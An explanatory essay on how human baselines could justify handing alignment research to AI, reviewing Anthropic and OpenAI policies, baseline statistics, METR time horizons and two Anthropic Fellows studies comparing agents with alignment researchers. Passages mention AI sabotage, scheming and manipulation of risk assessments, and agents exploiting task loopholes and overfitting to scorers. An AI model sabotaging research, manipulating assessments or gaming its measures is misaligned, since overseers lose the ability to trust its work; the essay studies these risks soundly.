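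Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this level should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [these recommendations] unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone might leave development to less careful rivals.

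Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay, if necessary, to match competitors who can all make such an argument for their own models. So the alarm's practical effect depends less on the human baseline than on what other companies are doing. Greenblatt's advice on when to defer similarly depends on how much time a company has.

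### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on the limits and revise them over time, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Permission to pass a limit would therefore depend on the safeguards and not on how well the AI performs.

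Unlike an alarm, such a ceiling could stop laboratories from building the AI that Greenblatt thinks deference requires. That would happen if they set it below the level of top human experts, and people would then have to do the hardest parts of alignment research themselves. If they set it far above that level, it would take effect only after AI had passed the point where he thinks it becomes needlessly hard to trust.

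A ceiling also needs a measure of ability. Altman and Brockman suggested one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *n* words, it is calculated from the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words, its perplexity is 4, meaning its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and it has historically improved along with models' other abilities.

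Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, is a strange way to compare AI with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at this kind of prediction than even small language models of the time, which could hardly have done a day's research. Because AI passed human level on this scale long ago, laboratories couldn't start from the human score and allow some margin above it. They would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which level of ability at research or hacking, and the answer might change with each new way of training models.

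Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a laboratory could build much more capable models and stay under the limit. Bowkis and colleagues also blame this kind of training for errors that human judges miss.

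### Looking for a condition for handoff

These policies mostly use human baselines as warning thresholds. None specifies how good an AI must be at research before people stop checking its work. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could replace the company's entire research staff would trigger safeguards, but the policy doesn't state that Anthropic may then let the model replace them, or what the company must first demonstrate about the quality of the model's judgement.

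Some parts of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy come close to addressing handoffs. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The threshold doesn't refer to human ability, which is an advantage here because it could apply to a company that hands research to a fairly mediocre AI without deliberately deciding to. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage.

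Anthropic also foresees that AI might do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments. In that case it recommends very high standards of evidence, including a thorough check of whether AI systems have manipulated it. This addresses scheming, but not the honest mistakes shared by thousands of copies of a model that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

One of Anthropic's goals is for its internal testers to find more ways around its models' safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Those participants are outsiders paid to look for such flaws. This is a whole-team baseline for finding errors, which is the kind of comparison a handoff needs. But the goal covers only one narrow task, and Anthropic has not said that outsiders may stop looking once it meets the goal.

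Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Readers would learn from such a report that a handoff had begun, but Anthropic can publish it after the model has started work.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, translates a passage in which Anthropic says it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models fully autonomously without effective human oversight and an adequate understanding of the process, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering revising its policy to keep the development of such models under human control, which would be a stricter condition. An AI couldn't meet it just by matching a human baseline for research skill, whether median, expert or whole-team. Once people could no longer follow the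 AI's work, further gains in its ability would make the condition harder to meet.

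## How to measure a human baseline credibly

A company that made human performance a condition for handing over research would first have to measure it, and most existing measurements are too weak for that purpose. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI model evaluations and concluded that their methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons, even though people often describe models as "super-human". They also recommended how to design, run and report a baseline, and turned these recommendations into the checklist they used for their review.

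*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests of AI models that work with both images and text. The reports for 52 of these tests gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for the people tested and only one stated their screen resolution. Readers of the other 48 can't tell how long people had to answer each question.

Two sets of guidelines address parts of the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, requires developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. *Best Practice* advises evaluators that human baselines "should themselves be statistically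 robust". It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its advice covers tests that software can grade, but not tests of whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level, which a handoff would depend on.

### The best of a small group

Evaluators often report the best score among a handful of people, and how good that score is depends on how many people they tested. Suppose they pick *n* people at random from a group and then pick one more. Each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, so the extra person has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of beating the best of the others. The best of *n* people therefore outperforms, on average, this share of the group:

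average position of the best of n = n/(n + 1)

The better of two people is at about the 67th percentile on average. The best of 28, the number of researchers in one direct comparison of AI and human alignment researchers, is at about the 97th.

| People tested | Average percentile of the best | Chance that the best is below the group's median | Chance of including someone from the top 10% | Chance of including someone from the top 1% |
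|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 83rd | 3% | 41% | 5% |
| 28 | 97th | Almost 0 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99th | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.7th | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If a company tests two people and says its model beat "the best human," there is a one-in-four chance that both people were worse than the median.

Even the 97th percentile may be far below the top. If about 600 people work full time on catastrophic AI risk, the best of 28 picked at random would rank about 21st on average. In a field where progress depends on a few people, the gap between the 21st-best researcher and the best could be larger than the gap between the 21st and the 300th.

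The formula also assumes that the sample is random, but leading researchers are the most likely to say no. If nobody in the top tenth has time to take part, the best of 28 volunteers is at about the 87th percentile, and no number of volunteers will get past the 90th. The top scorer was also probably lucky, so the winning score probably overstates their ability. Evaluators can correct for this by giving the winner a fresh set of tasks and using only the new score.

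### Equal numbers of attempts

AI can try a task many times cheaply, which gives it an advantage when evaluators compare best results. Suppose an AI makes *m* attempts and people make *n*, all of them independent and equally good. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so:

chance that the best attempt is the AI's = m/(m + n)

If a model produces 100 solutions and five experts produce one each, the model has a 95% chance of producing the best one even though it is no better than they are. If each side produces five solutions in total, the chance falls to 50%.

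Both assumptions can fail. If the model's 100 solutions are all the same, they amount to one attempt, and its chance of coming top is one in six. "Equally good" also has to mean that the attempts vary equally, not just that they have the same average. Suppose an AI always scores 60, while each of five people is equally likely to score 40 or 80. Both average 60, but the best human score beats the AI unless all five people score 40, which happens about 3% of the time.

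Comparing AI and people at equal numbers of attempts may not suit a company that pays for each attempt. If an AI attempt costs $20 and a person's costs $2,000, the company can buy a hundred AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. On a crisp task, it can test all hundred and keep the best, so comparing a hundred attempts with one reflects what it would get. But on a fuzzy task it often can't do this, so a typical AI attempt is the better guide. Evaluators should therefore report results both at equal attempts and at equal cost. The network also advises them to document how they combine repeated attempts, since taking the best, the average or the majority answer changes what the test measures.

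### Eight teams and one AI

A 2025 contest held by Epoch AI at MIT shows how these choices can reverse a result. According to *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Participants had a doctorate, a very strong undergraduate competition record or other evidence of exceptional mathematical ability. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The teams were compared with o4-mini-medium, a leading model at the time that has long since been overtaken.

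| Measure | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Best team | 26% | 22% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, adjusted to the difficulty of the full test | About 30% | About 37% |
| At least one team, adjusted in the same way | 52% | About 37% |

The AI solved 5 of the 23 problems. It beat the average team but lost to the best team, which solved 6, and to the pooled score. With so few problems, the AI's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 42% on similar problems, a range that includes every unadjusted human score in the table.

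The pooled score gives people eight tries at each problem and the AI only one. Epoch AI acknowledges this and guesses that a fair human score on the contest lies between 20% and 30%. Comparing the AI with the best team also favors people, because an AI as good as the teams would have had only a one-in-nine chance of finishing first. But the average team score is a little unfair to people, since no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects.

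Pooling helped much less than it would have if the teams' successes had been independent. In that case, eight teams that each had a 19% chance on every problem would together have solved about 81% of the problems. The actual teams together solved 35%, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems.

About 70% of the contest problems came from FrontierMath's hardest tier, compared with 40% of the full test, so Epoch AI reweighted the contest results to match the full test. This raised the AI's score to about 37%, but the same AI had scored only 19% when it took the full test. The AI beat the average team by 7 points or trailed it by 11, depending on which score one uses. Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment works. The easier contest problems may have been unusually easy for their tier.

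The organisers also chose problems to suit the participants' knowledge, because they wanted to compare reasoning and AI could already draw on more mathematics than any person. This was sensible for that purpose, but a university deciding whether to use the AI for its own mathematics would also want to count that advantage.

A university choosing between the AI and one of these teams would have had a slight reason to prefer the AI, but adding the AI to all eight teams would have produced no new solutions, because every problem it solved was also solved by at least one team.

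### Who the people are and how well they know the work

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It finds the task length, in human time, at which an AI has a 50% chance of success, and calls this the AI's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's set had grown to about 230 by March 2026.

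METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the baseliners as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow times less influence than an ordinary average does. For two people who take four and nine hours, the geometric mean is six hours, the square root of 4 × 9.

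METR's method leaves out people who fail. If three other baseliners gave up after ten hours, METR would still record the task as taking six hours, even though the median baseliner had not finished in ten. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failures makes AI look weaker than it is, because the tasks AI completes are harder for people than their recorded lengths imply.

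METR's baseliners have much less background on each task than someone who does such work every day, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would take. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer needs five hours to fix a fault that the software's maintainer could fix in one. An AI that can handle tasks of this difficulty would be rated at five hours if newcomers set the baseline, but only one hour if maintainers did.

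The newcomer's time is the right baseline for a company choosing between an AI and a freelancer. A company handing over its own research needs the maintainer's time, because its AI would replace people who have spent years on the project. To measure the maintainer's time, evaluators could recruit from the project's staff, or let outsiders practise on similar tasks until they stop getting faster. The AI often gets the equivalent of practice when evaluators use some of a test's questions to refine its prompts and settings. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for this and keeping the rest for the final score.

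Pay matters most on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to how often its baseliners succeed, because they had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The essay argues for using the data anyway, since an imperfect human comparison may be more informative than a fixed success rate. But if people stop because the money isn't worth another day's work, their failure rate measures patience as well as skill. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to the other participants, who therefore earned about $33 an hour for four and a half hours. A bonus for success helps, but people also need pay for their time, or those who expect to fail will leave early.

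Evaluators must also decide whether people may use AI, and then enforce the rule. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. A baseline without AI now excludes a tool that many mathematicians use. The safest design tests people with AI, people without AI, and AI alone. If people with AI do better than AI alone, removing the people would lower the quality of the work, even if AI alone easily beats people without AI.

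### More people or more tasks

A baseline from a few people on a few tasks is uncertain in two ways, because other people might have scored differently and other tasks might have favoured the other side. If every person does every task, the standard error of the measured gap between AI and people is roughly

standard error = √(a²/P + b²/T)

Here *P* is the number of people and *T* the number of tasks. The spread in overall skill between people is *a*, and *b* is how much the gap between the AI and the average person varies from task to task. (The formula ignores random variation within one person's work.)

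Suppose *a* is 10 points and *b* is 20, because the AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. With 28 people and 3 tasks, the standard error is 11.7 points. Recruiting 280 people instead would lower it only to 11.6, while giving the original 28 people 30 tasks would lower it to 4.1. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on people may therefore learn precisely how they compare with an AI on three tasks, but little about how they compare on research in general.

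ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals on METR's time horizons by only 14%. METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7.

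Adding people still helps when each task has only one or two. METR estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so one person might take from about 3 to 24 hours on an eight-hour task. If the errors are independent, as METR's calculation assumes, the geometric mean of four people's times would usually fall between about 5 and 13 hours. Adding people would not remove a bias that affects everyone. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

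Grading adds errors of its own. Graders who know which work came from an AI may mark it up or down, so evaluators should remove names, put everything in the same format and mix the work together. They can then ask graders to guess which pieces came from the AI. If the guesses are mostly right, the grading wasn't blind, and the evaluators should check whether suspected AI work got different marks from equally good human work. When software grades the work, the network advises checking its marks against human judgements on a representative sample. For a comparison between AI and people, this sample should include work by both, since a grader that is accurate on one may be biased on the other.

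### What each baseline needs

The median is the baseline that takes the fewest people to measure. If evaluators pick six people at random from a group, there is a 3% chance that all six score on the same side of the group's median, so the lowest and highest scores will enclose the median 97% of the time. With 28 people, the ninth-lowest and twentieth-lowest scores enclose it 96% of the time, and the range between them is usually much narrower.

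| Baseline | Whom to test | How many | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A random sample of a named group | Six for a rough range, about thirty for a useful one | The middle score and its range |
| Expert | A random sample from a list of people who do the work professionally | About thirty, in each specialism that matters | The full spread of scores, and how many people declined |
| Best human | Record holders, prizewinners or named specialists on each task | As many of the leading people as will take part | The best result, with the time, tools and number of attempts behind it |
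| Whole team | Established groups that keep their usual tools and reviews | Several groups, each of which counts as one | What the group delivers after its own checks, including the errors it misses |

The expert baseline depends most on the list from which evaluators choose the experts. A list of everyone who has published two alignment papers in the past three years would give a different baseline from a list of people one company wants to hire. Evaluators should fix the list, the tasks and the analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they can, perhaps without noticing, choose the definition of "expert" that gives the most striking comparison. Reporting several baselines together also helps. TasteVal, for example, compares AI research agents with median, expert and best-human results.

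A whole-team baseline needs teams that already work together. Epoch AI formed its teams for the contest, so their scores are weak evidence about a laboratory whose members have reviewed one another's work for years. Each team also counts as one observation, so a study of one laboratory with 200 researchers has a sample of one and provides almost no evidence of how much such laboratories vary. Few laboratories will spend months duplicating a project to provide a baseline, so evaluators may have to use completed projects, with their original notes, costs and mistakes.

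### Records, prizes and named specialists

A random sample of practical size won't reliably include the best person in a field, so evaluators have to look for exceptional results directly. Each way of doing this has a weakness.

A record is the best result anyone has achieved so far, so it draws on everybody who has tried, including people who would never join a study. GSO-Bench, for example, compares how much AI and expert developers speed up a program. But we may not know how many people tried or how long they took, in which case we can't give the AI the same number of attempts. The AI may also have seen the winning solution in training. And it is much easier to improve on an available solution than to reach the same result from scratch.

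Prizes attract people who believe they can win, and this self-selection, which would bias a random sample, helps to find the best performers. A large prize with months to compete should get closer to the best human performance than a contest lasting an afternoon. The organisers can also let people and AI systems compete on the same terms and count the attempts. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, because the problem may have been too difficult for people or the prize too small to attract those who could solve it.

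When a task has no public record of human performance, evaluators can use a named specialist as the baseline. They ask people in the field whom they would most trust with the task, then pay one of the nominees to do it. Naming the specialist lets readers judge the choice for themselves. Leading alignment researchers disagree about what good work is, so nominations for alignment tasks should come from several camps.

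All three risk letting a very small number of results represent "the best humans". One example is the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale of human groups, which, besides the positions given earlier, places skilled generalists at 1.54 and committees of experts at 2.97. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes its index as a single scale made from many benchmarks. The Lab's figures are on the scale of a closely related framework, not the index itself, so they aren't directly comparable with a model's published index score.

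The lab places its top performers at 4.53 but lists only two scores for them: a top player's 90% on a geography test, and 90% on a mathematics test from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score covers all levels of the mathematics test, but the lab used it for the hardest level. The skilled generalists' 40% on the same test came from one doctoral student in computer science, so the gap between the two groups on that test is based on only two people. The lab also defined the top performers by their exceptional scores rather than by a shared qualification, so the group was certain to look exceptional.

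The committee figure relies partly on Epoch AI's pooled 35%, but undergraduates made up roughly half of most of the teams, and a real committee would have had to agree on one answer to each problem. Its other source is a finance test on which experts agreed with one another 80% of the time, but that doesn't show how often they were right.

The lab used this scale to forecast that AI would reach top-performer level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but warned that the human data were sparse. GPT-5 scored 2.81 in 2025, so the forecast implies progress of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, a half-point error in the top performers' position would move the date by more than seven months in either direction. The top-performer figure is based on two scores, which matter as much as the trend in AI to a company planning a handoff around that date.

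### When the tasks become too long

Human baselines get harder to collect as AI improves, because the tasks that still challenge it take people longer. Suppose evaluators want four people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take a month of full-time work, or 160 hours. At $100 an hour this would cost $3.2 million, even if nobody gave up.

Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long people would take on them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

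When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR compared such estimates with the times people later took, and calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If that held for longer tasks, a task estimated at one month could take anywhere from about a week to four months. It may not hold, because METR could check the estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished.

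These errors also make the longest of many estimates more likely to be too long than too short. METR tried one correction for this, which lowered the 50% time horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended tasks. The human baseline thus came to rely partly on estimates instead of timed human attempts.

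Even an accurate human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The pattern measured on tasks of a few hours may not continue for tasks of several months.

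For some of the open-ended tasks, METR judged quality instead of time. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

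Expert graders make it possible to test work that would take a baseliner months, but their standard provides a human baseline only if they also grade human designs, without knowing which designs are human and which are the AI's. Suppose they reject all ten AI designs. If they accept 80% of the designs by experienced staff, the AI is clearly worse than the staff. If they accept only 20%, an AI exactly as good as the staff would still fail all ten times about 11% of the time.

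## AI and human alignment researchers compared directly

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which researchers work with Anthropic on AI safety, compared AI agents with human alignment researchers on problems that software can score without expert graders. The agents won on every problem that people also attempted. When a company considers handing research to AI systems, the weight it gives these wins should depend on which people the agents beat and what those people had a chance to do.

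### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. People will have the same problem if they ever need to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The teacher and the student were both small, openly available models, and the student had about eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. A student that copies its teacher exactly also copies the mistakes, so a good training method has to make the student more accurate than its teacher.

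The researchers scored each method by "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. In a made-up example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

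For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another trains it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23, which would raise the student in the invented example from 60% to 64.6%.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared results and code. After 800 agent-hours they reached a PGR of 0.97, equivalent to 79.4% in the example. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

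### What the human score of 0.23 represents

Two skilled people spent a week tuning published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. This is a useful baseline for a company that wants to know whether agents can improve on the literature. It is a poor guide to what researchers could invent, because the agents were free to invent new methods while the two people only tuned existing ones. The agents also started with working code for the human-tuned methods. The two people helped write the study, and they can't represent the median alignment researcher, let alone the best.

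The agents also had more time. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The comparison looks fairer on cost. Human participants in the August study earned $150 an hour, and at that rate 112 hours would cost $16,800, close to the agents' cost. A manager with about $18,000 to spend on this problem would have done much better with the agents.

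The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose their methods using the same questions that measured their success. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test had in effect become part of the search for methods.

People also contributed to the agents' result. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as combining two existing approaches. Nine agents without such directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. The directions thus seem to have contributed more than the researchers' own week of tuning, although each setup was tested with only one team, so some of the difference may be luck.

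Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, described choosing the directions as the only meaningful role that people played. But people also chose the problem, decided how to score it, and built the datasets, removing patterns that would let an agent guess the labels without solving the problem. They had the agents work on chatbot replies because the agents found too many ways around the problem in mathematics and coding.

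The agents also succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had approved only the ideas they found promising, they would have rejected some that worked. An expert's sense of what will work is less valuable on a well-defined task like this one, where ideas are easy to test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for lacking that sense.

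### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

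The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the model by half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had "vanished". That describes this trial fairly, but the trial tested only one method and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

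The method may not have been the agents' best. Anthropic's summary describes it as their most effective, but the description by Wen and colleagues matches a method with a PGR of 0.78, well below the leading 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they elicited the model's preferences was at fault, and they say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

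A company that wants better production models would therefore draw a more cautious conclusion from this study than one that wants promising ideas for its staff to develop. The human baseline of 0.23 doesn't help the first company choose, because it also comes from the small models.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues used more problems and more people in the August study. They assigned a team of five agents, this time running on Claude Opus 4.8, to each of ten alignment failures. The agents trained small open models to misbehave less. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A team could continue for up to 48 hours, and its agents read one another's results as they worked.

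The score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. It works like PGR, with the untrained model's score in place of the teacher's and a perfect score as the upper limit. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method scores zero overall if it makes no progress on one benchmark, or if it significantly lowers the model's results on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

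The human participants were 28 researchers from Surge AI's expert pool. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each worked on the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in writing. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission.

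This produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods, but the researchers who proposed them had no chance to see the results and try again.

| Failure | Human ideas | Agent methods | Best human idea | Best agent method | Hours until the agents passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 163 | 51% | 82% | 9.7 |
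| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 7 | 152 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 4 | 221 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 151 | 2% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 162 | 0% (23% before the ability check) | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 170 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | 44 | 0% | 96% | 0 |

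The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap in the main run and averaged 85% over several runs. The six human ideas averaged 20%. The best valid one closed 51%, while another would have closed 68% but damaged the model's other abilities too much. Anthropic said the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which fits a comparison of 82% with the invalid idea's 68%. Compared with the best valid human idea, the agents' result was about 60% better.

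The agents were also much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. A full 48-hour run would cost $960. These figures exclude the cost of processors, which the human ideas also required.

### About four human ideas against 150 methods

The 30 human ideas come to about four per failure, compared with roughly 150 scored methods per failure from the agents. If all the ideas were independent and equally good, the *m*/(*m* + *n*) formula would give an agent's method about a 97% chance of scoring highest on a given failure. With the numbers in the table, the agents would win on all seven failures about 77% of the time. Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that an agent's idea is better than a researcher's.

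This calculation is only a guide, because the agents' attempts build on one another. A team that copies its leading method and improves one part will do better than a team that starts over each time, but its attempts will be more alike. Chen and colleagues point out that random error in the scoring also inflates the best of 150 scores.

The study compared the researchers' first drafts with the agents' final ones. The times in the table suggest that without the extra attempts, the agents would not have beaten the best human idea on six of the seven failures. On jailbreaks, the agents worked for 14.5 hours before they passed an idea that closed only 10% of the gap. All four human ideas for reducing social bias scored zero, but so did everything the agents tried in their first 6.7 hours.

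A researcher whose method closed 68% of the deception gap but failed the check for damage to other abilities might have fixed the damage by training more gently. The agents could make that kind of correction dozens of times.

Chen and colleagues print the best human and agent methods for reducing deception, and the two use much the same idea. Each trains the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The researcher's version focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure. After 163 attempts, the agents had a more refined version of an idea a person had thought of in a day.

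Chen and colleagues also ran 30 new teams that each started from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. An equally reasonable conclusion is that the human ideas were as good a starting point as the agents' own, and that most of the original difference came from testing and revision. The experiment can't settle this, because the agents were free to abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

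The teams without a human idea still had human help, because every team began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique people published in 2023.

Human directions helped a lot in April but not at all in August. The April directions were vague and kept the agents working on different things, while the August ideas were detailed, which may explain some of the difference. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The newer agents may also have needed less help. Neither experiment tested a supervisor who looks at the results every few hours and suggests what to try next, as a good one would.

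The revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) calls the human methods "one-shot". It treats its result as evidence for dividing the work, not as a direct comparison. People would choose the measures, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

### Typical researchers and the strongest ones

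The agents look very good against a median baseline. On social bias and reward hacking, no human idea scored above zero, so the median idea also scored zero. The argument for replacement is strongest when a company would otherwise ask an ordinary researcher for one untested proposal. That company should use the agents, because they deliver a tested method for less money.

The result is weaker evidence about how experts perform in their normal work. The participants were clearly professionals, but they had to submit a plan without running the experiments that professionals would normally run. In April the researchers could run experiments, but there were only two of them and they kept to published methods. A fair expert baseline would combine the strengths of both studies by giving perhaps thirty researchers the same processors, scoring system and 48 hours as the agents, and letting them invent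 any method they liked. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $216,000, a small sum for a company deciding whether to hand over its alignment research.

Neither study provides a best-human baseline. For power seeking, the "best human idea" was the only human idea. For jailbreaks, it was the best of seven, all from people who accepted a day's paid work through an outside company. Chen and colleagues say their baseline may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, more resources and stronger incentives to develop good ideas. If alignment progress depends on a few exceptional people, as some in the field believe, beating these 28 people doesn't show that the agents could replace the exceptional ones.

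An exceptional researcher might also have little advantage on this kind of problem, because an agent team that can test 150 variations in two days may soon catch up with even a brilliant first idea. The strongest researchers might make more difference by noticing a failure that nobody has measured yet, but neither study included that task for humans or AI.

### Anthropic's own training as the baseline

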